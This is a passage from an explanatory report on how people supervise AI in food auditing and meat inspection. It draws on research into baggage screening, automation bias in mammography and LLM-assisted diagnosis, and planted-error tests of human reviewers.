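*Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the FRC, Britain's financial audit regulator, distinguishes the risk that AI output is deficient from the risk that people misuse it. Source links help with deficient output. To guard against misuse, a certification body needs a record of which sources the auditor opened before she signed, the same kind of record the curry factory needs for its labels.

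### One question, from record to signature

The curry factory, which already has an FSSC 22000 certificate, is an example of how these controls could work together. The auditor needs to establish whether staff checked the temperature of every batch and acted when one missed the limit. The AI has read the log for 28 nights, at 12 batches a night, and reports that all 336 readings were below 5°C.

1. The answer links to images of 28 pages, and the system shows that it expected 28. No page is missing.
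2. The software has marked six readings as uncertain. The auditor opens them and finds that five are right. The sixth, which the software read as 3.4, is an 8.4 from 12 March. The space for what staff did about it is blank.
3. She challenges the answer. The system records her name, the time, the original answer and her reason.
4. She opens four more pages at random, all of which the software read with high confidence. It read every digit correctly. But the four pages, which should come from different shifts, are in the same handwriting and the same ink. The page for 12 March is in a different hand.
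5. She goes to the chiller and asks. The supervisor normally fills in the log himself at the end of the week. He was away on 12 March, and the relief worker used the thermometer.
6. She reports that staff don't monitor the chilling step, and grades this as a major nonconformity. She attaches the images and her notes of the conversation.
7. The technical reviewer opens the images and disagrees with the grade. Invented records put the integrity of the certification at stake, which is one of FSSC's grounds for a critical nonconformity. The auditor accepts this and changes the grade.
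8. A colleague who took no part in the audit reads the evidence and signs the decision to suspend the certificate. The certification body records the names of the reviewer and the decider, with the dates.

She found the failed batch by using the confidence level, but she discovered the fraud from pages the software had read perfectly. If she had checked only the uncertain readings, she would probably have reported one bad night in an otherwise good month.

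### Health certificates at the port

Software can read import papers in much the same way. By the time of the workshop, the FSA and software developers were exploring language models for this purpose. The papers for a container of frozen prawns would include an invoice, a packing list and a health certificate, in which an authority in the exporting country vouches for the food. The AI would sort the papers, recognise the text, and extract details such as the species, weight, processing plant and container seal number. It would then compare the documents with each other and with the current import rules, and flag anything odd.

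A misread seal number may hold up a good container, but the importer will soon complain. A misread plant number is more dangerous if it matches a plant that the importing country has approved, because the container may go through and nobody will object. The AI can flag a missing laboratory report only if the rules it has retrieved require one.

Forged papers are harder to detect because a careful forger makes the certificate agree with the invoice, so a match between them is not evidence that either is genuine. The officer needs a check from outside the bundle, such as asking the exporting authority whether it issued the certificate. An AI system that covered several ports could help by detecting the same certificate number at two of them on the same day, or a sudden rise in a product from a country that has never exported it before. But an officer who handles the paper may notice a printed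 stamp that should be in wet ink, which a summary would leave out.

Workshop participants would not name an accuracy at which officers could stop checking. They wanted the AI to show a confidence level and the reasons for its result, and to leave the decision to the officer, who can also open the container. Whether the officer opens it may depend on another model's prediction of risk.

### The inspectors' notes

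The FSA has also tried generative AI on its own inspectors' records. In a written answer to Parliament, *Food Standards Agency* (2025), the health minister Andrew Gwynne described a pilot in which a mobile app collates notes during inspections of meat businesses. Inspectors had been writing their observations on paper while carrying a lot of equipment. The FSA hoped the app would make reports more uniform and improve its data quality.

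This is a safer use of AI than summarising a factory's records for someone who doesn't know the factory. The inspector made the visit and wrote the notes, so she can recognise a mistake as long as she reads the result while she still remembers the visit. But making the notes uniform can remove useful details. "Drain smells again, ask what happened to last month's repair" could become "Drainage requires attention", and the next inspector wouldn't know that the repair had failed or that anyone had been suspicious.

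The FSA does not appear to have published results from the pilot. The agency could test the app by keeping the original notes for a random sample of inspections and having a second inspector count the facts that the AI kept, changed, omitted or added.

Published error rates for language models on food compliance documents are just as hard to find. Kiwa gives none for its report-drafting tool. FSSC's rules require certification bodies to test accuracy before they use AI, so some presumably have figures, but the rules don't require them to publish any. In Ferguson's survey, about 71 percent of those who answered felt able to trust the data and answers they got from AI, although many added that they check them first. A useful published figure would separate failings the AI invented from those it missed.

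## Airport baggage screening: rare targets and planted test images

Food businesses and certifiers publish few figures on how often people catch an AI's mistakes. Airports have measured something similar for years by showing baggage screeners X-ray images of weapons that are not in the bag. The work resembles meat inspection. A screener views one image after another for a few seconds each, and nearly every bag is harmless. At some airports, software marks suspicious areas, and a second officer opens any doubtful bag, much as a doubtful carcass goes to the side rail.

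The two jobs also differ. Terrorists try to hide their bombs, and an X-ray image stays on the screen while the screener decides, whereas a chicken passes the inspector in half a second. Food defects are far more common than bombs. A meat inspector may see dozens of diseased carcasses in a day, while most screeners will never see a real bomb. The airport results therefore probably apply best to rarer food hazards, such as a disease that turns up a few times a year.

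### What people miss when targets are rare

In the best-known experiment on rare targets, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers, not screeners, look for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping objects (*Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, 2005). When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools. When only one in a hundred did, they missed 30 percent and were much quicker to answer that there was no tool. In 2007 Wolfe's group repeated the experiment with realistic X-ray images of bags. The share of targets missed rose from 20 percent to 46 percent when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 percent to 2 percent.

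Training doesn't remove this prevalence effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, gave new American screeners five sets of bags, with weapons rare in all but the fourth. The screeners did better in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where weapons were rare again, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. A meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

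Some of these misses happen because people press the wrong button. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that people who almost always answer "no" start answering too quickly, and that they can correct many of these errors if given the chance. An airport could give screeners that chance with a button that recalls the last bag. This would be harder in a poultry plant, where two birds pass the inspector every second.

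The effect also matters for how an abattoir tests its inspectors. Suppose half the test photographs show disease, and the inspectors miss 7 percent of those. If the laboratory results carried over exactly, which nobody has shown, the same inspectors would miss 30 percent of cases on a line where one carcass in a hundred was diseased. That is 15 out of every 50 diseased carcasses, rather than the three or four expected from the test.

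### A higher threshold for "yes"

People who miss rare targets have not usually become worse at recognising them. They want more evidence before they say "yes".

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, separates these two things. Suppose an inspector feels more suspicious of some carcasses than others, and rejects a carcass when her suspicion exceeds a threshold. Diseased carcasses arouse on average 2.5 standard deviations more suspicion than healthy ones, but the two groups overlap. If she sets her threshold halfway between the averages, she misses 11 percent of diseased carcasses and wrongly rejects 11 percent of healthy ones. If she raises it by three-quarters of a standard deviation, she misses 31 percent and wrongly rejects only 2 percent.

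Researchers can calculate both quantities from the hit rate H (the share of targets found) and the false-alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. The inspector's d′, her ability to tell the two groups apart, is 2.5 in both cases, while her threshold c rises from 0 to 0.75. Researchers also call d′ "sensitivity", but it is not the share of diseased items found. The formulas assume that suspicion varies by the same amount in both groups. Buser (2023) found in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* that a related measure without this assumption works better for X-ray images.

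Raising the threshold can be reasonable. Among 10,000 carcasses of which 100 are diseased, the inspector who raises hers misses 20 more diseased carcasses but wrongly rejects about 820 fewer healthy ones. If every mistake were equally bad, she would be right to do it. In food safety, a miss usually does much more harm than an unnecessary second look, but the complaints she hears will mostly be about the healthy carcasses she rejected.

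Rarity also affects how long people look. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, concluded that people have one threshold for calling an object a target and another for giving up the search, and that both change with how often targets appear. Eye-tracking studies support this, including *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, which found that people look directly at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare and so may never look at the target.

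Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People's thresholds for reporting a target were much higher when targets were rare, by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects. Most studies used a target prevalence of 2 to 5 percent, and few went below 1 percent, where much real screening takes place.

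They also found a larger shift when experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right. With rare targets, that feedback mostly confirms that "no" was correct. Real inspectors seldom get such feedback. A vet who passes a diseased pig, for example, will probably never find out. Laboratory studies may therefore exaggerate the effect.

If the problem is the threshold, more training in what an abscess looks like may not solve it. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower answers and having two people search together. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms.

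### Twenty minutes at the screen

Attention can also decline over a long shift, but this is a separate problem. A well-rested inspector can start work with too high a threshold for flagging items, and she has no reason to lower it after a break.

EU rules allow screeners to view X-ray images for only 20 minutes before taking a break or changing tasks. American screeners have had a 30-minute limit, and Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015), at Sandia National Laboratories, wrote that its origin was unclear. The EU limit probably comes from laboratory research on vigilance, according to Buser. But the signal in classic vigilance experiments appears only briefly, while an image in a screening task stays until the viewer moves on, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Inspecting chickens on a moving line is closer to those experiments in this respect than airport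 screening is.

Buser had two groups of screeners examine X-ray images for an hour in a laboratory. One group took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes and the other took none. Breaks made no difference to the screeners' ability to detect threats, which held steady in both groups for the full hour. However, their thresholds for flagging an image shifted over time, and the session without breaks may have been more stressful.

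Buser then followed screeners at a European airport for four months while they worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint for up to an hour at a time. Their hit rate fell over time only when they were screening many images a minute. Screeners varied greatly in how long they worked and how long they wanted to work, so the tired ones may have stopped early. She suggests that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. Abattoirs should be cautious about copying that, because the heavy load under which performance fell is normal on a poultry line.

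### A red frame in the wrong place

Airports also use explosives detection systems, software that checks each X-ray image before the screener does and draws a red frame around any area that might contain explosives. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) reports that good systems detect 75 to 90 percent of bombs and raise false alarms on 6 to 20 percent of other bags. An airport can let the screener judge each alarm on the screen, or send every bag with an alarm straight to the second officer, an arrangement known as automated decision.

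In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, Adrian Schwaninger's research group in Switzerland compared automated decisions with letting screeners judge the software's alarms and with giving screeners no software. Automated decisions gave better detection than either alternative, but slightly more false alarms. Screeners with less than a year's experience gained a lot from the software.

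Screeners do worse when they judge alarms themselves partly because they learn to ignore the alarms. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 screeners with systems of varying quality. When a system raised false alarms on 20 percent of bags, only three alarms in ten were right, and screeners dismissed about half of the correct alarms on bombs that were hard to see. Many inspection systems would have an even lower share of correct alarms. In the abattoir example, only about one in seven of the camera's flags was right.

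The 2025 experiment examined a different danger, that of an alarm in the wrong place. The software was designed to detect only bombs, but screeners also had to find guns and knives. Huegli and colleagues tested 112 professional screeners and analysed the results of 99. Each judged 534 bags, with up to 15 seconds per bag. The software correctly marked 48 of 64 bombs and raised 32 false alarms. For one group, all the false alarms were on harmless bags; for another, they were all on bags with a gun or knife outside the red frame; and for a third, they were split evenly between the two.

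Screeners missed more knives when the frame was in the wrong place. The researchers had expected little or no effect on guns, which are easier to see. They recommend either automating the decision or giving screeners clear instructions. Weapons appeared in 24 percent of the bags in the experiment, far more often than at an airport, so the size of the effect in daily work is unknown. Two of the four researchers also belong to the centre that supplied the simulator.

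The equivalent in an abattoir would be a camera that marks a smear of faeces on a pig's leg while the inspector misses an abscess on its neck. Even a correct mark could do harm, because the inspector may look only at the mark and believe he has examined the whole carcass. A plant could reduce this risk by sending flagged carcasses for a complete examination and telling the examiner that there was a flag, but not where.

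Sending everything that either checker doubts to a second examination means re-examining many harmless items. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* compares human and machine decisions on 33,819 X-ray images, with an expert reviewing both. The machine missed 339 images that the human correctly rejected, and the human missed 840 that the machine correctly rejected. Letting either one reject an item would have caught all of these, but it would also have stopped 5,697 harmless items, or 23 percent of the harmless total. The results have no category for items that both missed. Those items would still get through, as in the two-checker calculation for carcasses, so the results can't show how good the pair was.

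### Weapons that aren't in the bag

Airports use threat image projection to raise the prevalence of threats that screeners see and to measure how well they detect them. The system blends a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener rejects the bag, a message explains that the threat was fictional. If she passes it, she learns that she missed it. Airports do this to about 1 to 4 percent of images, according to Buser.

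Unlike the feedback that made things worse in the laboratory, this feedback mostly comes when there was something to find, so it reminds the screener that threats occur instead of confirming that they don't.

The system also records a hit rate for each screener. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that at many EU airports, a screener whose rate falls below a minimum has to take extra training and pass a test before returning to the screen. Buser found that an individual score needs about 100 planted images to be acceptably reliable. At a planting rate of 2 percent, that means 5,000 bags. Agencies also need to collect the scores. GAO (2016), the US Congress's audit office, had to recommend that the Transportation Security Administration gather complete data on its assessments of X-ray operators and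 analyse them nationally.

Screeners can recognise some of the fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from their own airport. After correcting for the way they had chosen the images, they estimated that 34 percent looked unrealistic, for example because the weapon seemed to pass through another object or lay where no terrorist would put it. The problem affected 65 percent of images in which the system had projected the weapon onto loose items in a tray, but only 8 percent of those with a bag. A screener who learns to spot bad fakes will get a good score without getting better at finding weapons. The airport's 88 percent hit rate on planted images may partly reflect this skill.

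Airports can check screeners' scores on planted images against covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a real weapon through screening. Buser used such tests and concluded that planted images can be a valid measure of how well screeners detect real threats.

Planting also changes the behaviour it measures. A screener who sees a gun in one bag in 50 probably flags bags more readily than one who never sees any, so her score describes how she works while the planting continues. Planting is partly meant to improve detection, but how much it does so is less certain. A planting rate of 2 percent is still in the range where Wolfe's volunteers missed many targets. In a breast-screening experiment, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image. An employer should use planted items mainly to measure detection and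 not rely on them to improve it.

### Planting an AI's mistakes

A food business or authority could test a person who supervises an AI in the same way, by planting known errors in the AI's output. The curry factory's technical manager could be given a label report with its conclusion reversed, and an auditor who checks AI summaries could be given a chill log in which the software appears to have read 8.4°C as 3.4°C.

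The best errors to plant are ones the AI has made, which means keeping those that careful checks uncover. The person checking the AI's work must also have the evidence she needs to find them. If she misses an error that she could have found only in a document she never receives, the fault is in the system rather than with her. Similarly, if most misses come in the last hour before a delivery deadline, she probably needs a lighter workload more than training.

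Tests are harder to set up for carcass inspection. If the inspector works from a screen, the system can show him an old image of a diseased carcass with a green "clear" beside it. If he watches the real line, the plant needs a real diseased carcass, and a second person must keep it out of the cutting room. Label checks need the same protection so that a planted error the manager approves doesn't reach the printer.

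The number of planted errors depends on how sure the employer wants to be. If an inspector misses a share p of errors, the chance that she catches all of n planted ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5 percent and n at 59, that chance is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 percent. So if she catches all 59, the employer can be 95 percent confident that she misses fewer than 5 percent. Fifty-eight would not quite be enough. If she misses one, the employer can reach the same confidence only with a larger test:

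| To show with 95% confidence that she misses fewer than | Planted errors if she catches all | Planted errors if she misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The employer has to decide on the size of the test beforehand, because adding more errors after each miss until the result looks good would make the confidence figure meaningless.

Requiring a perfect score on 59 errors is also harsh. An inspector who misses only 2 percent of errors, well within the limit, would catch all 59 just 30 percent of the time. An employer who disciplined every inspector who missed one would punish most of its good inspectors and give the rest a strong reason to find out which items were planted.

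Planting 59 errors also takes a long time when each reviewer reads few reports. If the technical manager reads 23 reports a day and one in 50 contains a planted error, she needs about 128 working days to see all 59. Ten managers together would need about 13 days, but the result would be an average for the group, so one careless manager could go unnoticed.

### Hazards that nobody has planted

The calculation applies only to errors like the planted ones. Suppose that two of the 59 involved undeclared soya and the manager caught both. The employer could then be 95 percent confident only that she misses fewer than 78 percent of undeclared soya errors. It would learn nothing from the test about how often she misses an allergen that was in none of the planted errors.

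People seem to adjust to how often each kind of target appears, not just to how often any target appears. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied millions of searches in a game where players look for illegal items in luggage. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared in more than 1 percent of searches, but only 27 percent of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15 percent, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players are not professional screeners, and the stakes were lower. But if inspectors behave the same way, a library of planted errors that contains only common ones could teach them to look for those and neglect everything else.

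An employer can add rare errors to the library and regularly replace the old ones, preferably with some that the inspector has never seen in training, but it can't plant a hazard that nobody has thought of. In 2007 and 2008, for example, Chinese companies added melamine, an industrial chemical, to pet food ingredients and milk to make the protein content look higher. A test designed a few years earlier would probably have included watered-down milk, and an inspector could have caught every case of it without thinking to look for melamine.

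## Mammography: following wrong advice, and dividing the work

Medical researchers have already given experts deliberately wrong AI advice and counted how often they followed it. Much of this work concerns mammography, which uses X-rays to examine the breast. In a screening programme, a radiologist reads the images and either clears the woman or recalls her for further tests. Screening finds cancer in about five or six women per thousand, close to the rate of disease in the earlier example of 10,000 carcasses.

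### Twelve wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

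| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the advice was right | Rated correctly when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half the ratings right when the advice was wrong. The supposed AI was right on 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70 percent. If the percentages in the table apply to those 40, inexperienced radiologists got about 62 percent right overall, moderately experienced ones 64 percent and very experienced ones 71 percent, so the first two groups did worse than the advice they were supposed to check.

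The review *Augmentation or erosion?* considers the experiment strong evidence that people follow wrong advice, because it compares each radiologist with herself. It also warns against applying the percentages to real clinics, since the AI was simulated and its suggestions were wrong unusually often. Every reading came with advice, so the gap between the columns combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. A rating could also count as wrong without changing whether the woman would be recalled.

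People also behave differently in a test. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, gave radiologists old screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Without AI, the radiologists found 81 percent of the cancers, while the original screeners had found 61 percent of them. With AI, the radiologists found 75 percent but wrongly suspected far fewer healthy women. A test like this can show that advice changes people's decisions, but it is a poor guide to how many cancers a clinic will miss.

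### When the software marks nothing

A more recent experiment used mistakes that a commercial AI system had made itself. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten readers from Britain's NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examine 60 cases without AI and then again with it six weeks later. The AI marked suspicious areas and gave each a score.

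The set included 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median reader found 71 percent of these without AI (about ten) and 39 percent with it (five or six). Eye tracking showed that readers also looked at these cases slightly less closely when they had the AI. Their eyes stopped 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without it. Looking less closely can probably explain only part of the fall, and some readers may have seen the cancer but dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

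False alarms did less harm. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39 percent with AI and 21 percent without it. The scores the AI gave its marks may have reassured them. In one healthy case, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did after seeing the AI's three marks, which had low scores of 35, 35 and 10 percent.

False alarms from AI may sway less experienced readers more. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for weak spots in brain arteries. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 percent. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63 percent.

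These results matter for any camera that flags carcasses. Even if an abattoir tells its inspectors that the camera only adds warnings, they may still treat a bird without a warning as cleared.

### Doctors with a faulty chatbot

People also follow wrong advice when it is given as text. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the doctors received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions with serious errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases.

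In the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors averaged 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning with sound advice and 73.3 percent with faulty advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Because only half the cases contained errors, scores on those cases probably fell further. The doctors put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases with sound advice and 76.1 percent with faulty advice.

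This trial resembles a technical manager's check of an AI-written safety plan more closely than mammography does. The doctors had other reference material, could ignore the chatbot and had about 12 minutes per case. But the researchers wrote the errors to be plausible, and the trial can't show how often an unaltered chatbot would make similar ones.

### One reader or two

Sweden has tested a different use of AI, in real screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every examination. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers compared this with a procedure in which an AI score determined whether one or two radiologists read a woman's images. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how it worked:

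1. The AI scores each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer.
2. Examinations that score up to 9 go to one radiologist, and those that score 10 go to two. If the software fails to give a score, two radiologists read the images as usual.
3. The radiologist can see the score, but first reads the images without the AI's marks. If the score is 8 or higher, she then turns on marks that highlight suspicious areas.
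4. She clears the woman, recalls her, or refers a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decide together.

Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. Radiologists were also told to recall women in the top 1 percent for risk unless the AI was obviously wrong.

The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one procedure or the other between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the final results. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screenings, after the woman has been cleared.

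| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings, mainly because one radiologist instead of two read the mammograms of about 49,000 women. They still found 29 percent more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms.

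The result for interval cancers is less decisive. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand that the AI procedure would be acceptable if it led to at most 20 percent more interval cancers. It met that test, but they did not show that it reduced interval cancers. With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Of the 76, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not yet invaded surrounding tissue.

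### Advice on where to look

In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, every mammogram came with a suggested answer. In MASAI, the AI mainly determined how much human attention each examination received. At least one radiologist looked at every woman's images, and the AI left most women's images unmarked.

The radiologists still knew the score, and the researchers wanted it to influence them. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias". Knowing that cancer is very rare among low-scoring women should make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women, while a high score should make them look harder. But a cancer with a low score may be missed, because only one radiologist reads the scan and has reason to expect no cancer. Judging by the sensitivity figures, this harm seems to have been smaller than the benefit elsewhere.

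The radiologists often overruled the AI. It put 655 examinations in the highest-risk group, and the radiologists were instructed to recall all of these women except in cases of obvious mistakes, but they recalled only 38.9 percent. If they had followed the AI every time, they would have recalled about 400 more women, most of them presumably healthy.

The AI can also replace one of the two readers. A team led by Karin Dembrower at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm found that one radiologist and an AI, reading independently, did about as well as two radiologists, AuntMinnie reported in 2023.

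MASAI can't show which part of its procedure helped most, because the researchers introduced the scores, the marks and the single reading together. They also used only one AI product and one make of X-ray machine, and 16 radiologists at a single centre read all the mammograms.

### When the pair does worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

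The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, adding the AI improved on both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Two tasks from a single set of experiments show the difference:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
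| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. For example, people who can't distinguish fake reviews from real ones also can't tell when the AI has misclassified one.

A simple calculation shows how a checker can make things worse. Let p be the share of the AI's answers that are right, a the share of those right answers that the checker leaves alone, and b the share of wrong answers that she corrects. The pair's accuracy is:

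p × a + (1 − p) × b

If an AI is right about 95 of every 100 food labels and a technical manager wrongly overrules 2 percent of its right answers, she introduces 1.9 errors. To improve on the AI's accuracy, she must correct more than 38 percent of its five errors. If the AI is right about 99 labels in 100, she introduces almost two errors and has only one to correct, so she lowers the accuracy even if she catches it.

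However, safety depends on the kind of mistakes made as well as the number. Leaving out a necessary allergen warning is a much bigger mistake than printing an unnecessary one. A company could let the manager add a warning alone but require a second opinion before she removes one. Her overrides might then lower overall accuracy but still make the food safer.

The meta-analysis has limits as a guide to food inspection. Results varied greatly between experiments, the AI systems are now old, and the participants ranged from doctors to people doing small online jobs. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task. Their average result was positive, but too uncertain to show that dividing the work helps.

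### Remedies for over-reliance

Vaccaro and colleagues found that two possible remedies, showing how confident the AI is and explaining its answers, made no significant difference on average. They suggest that researchers spend less effort on both. An explanation may help a person who can judge it, but a fluent explanation of a wrong answer can also make the answer more convincing.

Confidence scores can still help in some designs. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, an AI that scored suspicious areas from 1 to 100 improved radiologists' overall ability to separate 75 cancers from 75 healthy cases. Average reading time was about 31 seconds with the AI and 29 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In the study by Taib and colleagues, cases with four or more marks took 34 seconds, compared with 25 for cases with none. Showing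 every weak suspicion can therefore slow readers down, although cases with many marks may also be harder to read.

A follow-up to the chatbot trial tested a stronger warning. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The preprint's abstract doesn't report how much extra time the warning took.

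The ratings came from three other language models, so part of the gain may have come from better AI advice rather than more careful doctors. A certification body could copy the idea by having a second model check each audit summary against the original records. But if both models made the same mistake, such as misreading 8.4 as 3.4, the summary would still get a green light.

The evidence for training is weaker. All the doctors in the first chatbot trial had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically, and the faulty advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. The course was also general, and practice on an AI's known errors might work better. According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch has suggested teaching users how a system reaches its conclusions and making them feel accountable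 for their own decisions, but his experiment tested neither.

The most direct remedy for following wrong advice is to form one's own judgement before seeing the AI's. MASAI used a partial version, since radiologists read the images before turning on the AI's marks but could already see its score. The trial did not compare this with showing the marks immediately, so the effect of delaying them is unknown. It also counted readings rather than minutes, which leaves out any time the second look added. The effect on a technical manager's time is easier to predict. If she has to read the specifications and write down her answer before she sees the AI's conclusion, the AI saves her little time on that label.

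### Carcasses, documents and missing follow-up

Radiologists and other doctors followed wrong advice, and experience reduced the problem but did not remove it. Meat inspectors and auditors probably do the same, but the size of the effect could be very different. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* urges similar caution even within medicine, because no comparable experiment has yet given sonographers wrong suggestions during live ultrasound scanning. Poultry inspection differs from mammography even more than ultrasound does. A radiologist in the study by Taib and colleagues took about half a minute per case, while an inspector may have less than half a second per bird. Inspectors can look first and consult the camera afterwards at a side rail, but this is not practical on the line.

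MASAI's labour saving is also hard to copy in food inspection. The Swedish researchers removed the second of two readers from most examinations. A poultry plant with one inspector on the line has no second reader to remove, and if a camera were used to select which birds the inspector looked at, no person would check most of them. Certification appears to have a second reader in the technical reviewer, but the reviewer usually reads the auditor's report and not the factory's records.

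The Swedish radiologists were also unusually well qualified to overrule an AI. Eleven of the 16 read more than 5,000 screening examinations a year. An official veterinarian may have comparable practice with carcasses, but the staff of a small factory who ask a chatbot to write their HACCP plan may have no experience with such plans. The meta-analysis suggests that a checker who knows less than the AI will often make its answers worse.

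In medicine, too, later evidence can show whether a decision was right. In MASAI, the researchers checked the medical records of every recalled woman, tissue samples confirmed the cancers, and two years of follow-up revealed many of those that screening had missed. Such feedback may also have improved the radiologists' work. With AI, they found 20 percent more cancers among the first 80,000 women and 29 percent more in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have got used to reading with AI, and perhaps trusted it more as they learned the results for women they had recalled.

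Food inspectors rarely get such feedback, so an abattoir would have to create its own by re-examining a random sample of passed carcasses. It would have plenty to sample from, since a line running at 140 birds a minute handles as many chickens in 13 hours as there were women in the MASAI trial. Documents are easier to follow up because the originals still exist. A certification body could randomly assign audits to be done with or without AI summaries, then have another auditor read the complete records and count what was missed in each group.

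## Colonoscopy: losing skill after working with AI

In the mammography experiments, radiologists followed wrong AI advice while it was on the screen. Colonoscopy researchers have studied how well people work after the AI is turned off again. This matters to any abattoir that expects its inspectors to take over when the camera fails.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible camera through the large bowel. She looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes those she finds. AI software can mark suspected growths on the video as she works. The usual measure of her work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

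### A six-point fall in Poland

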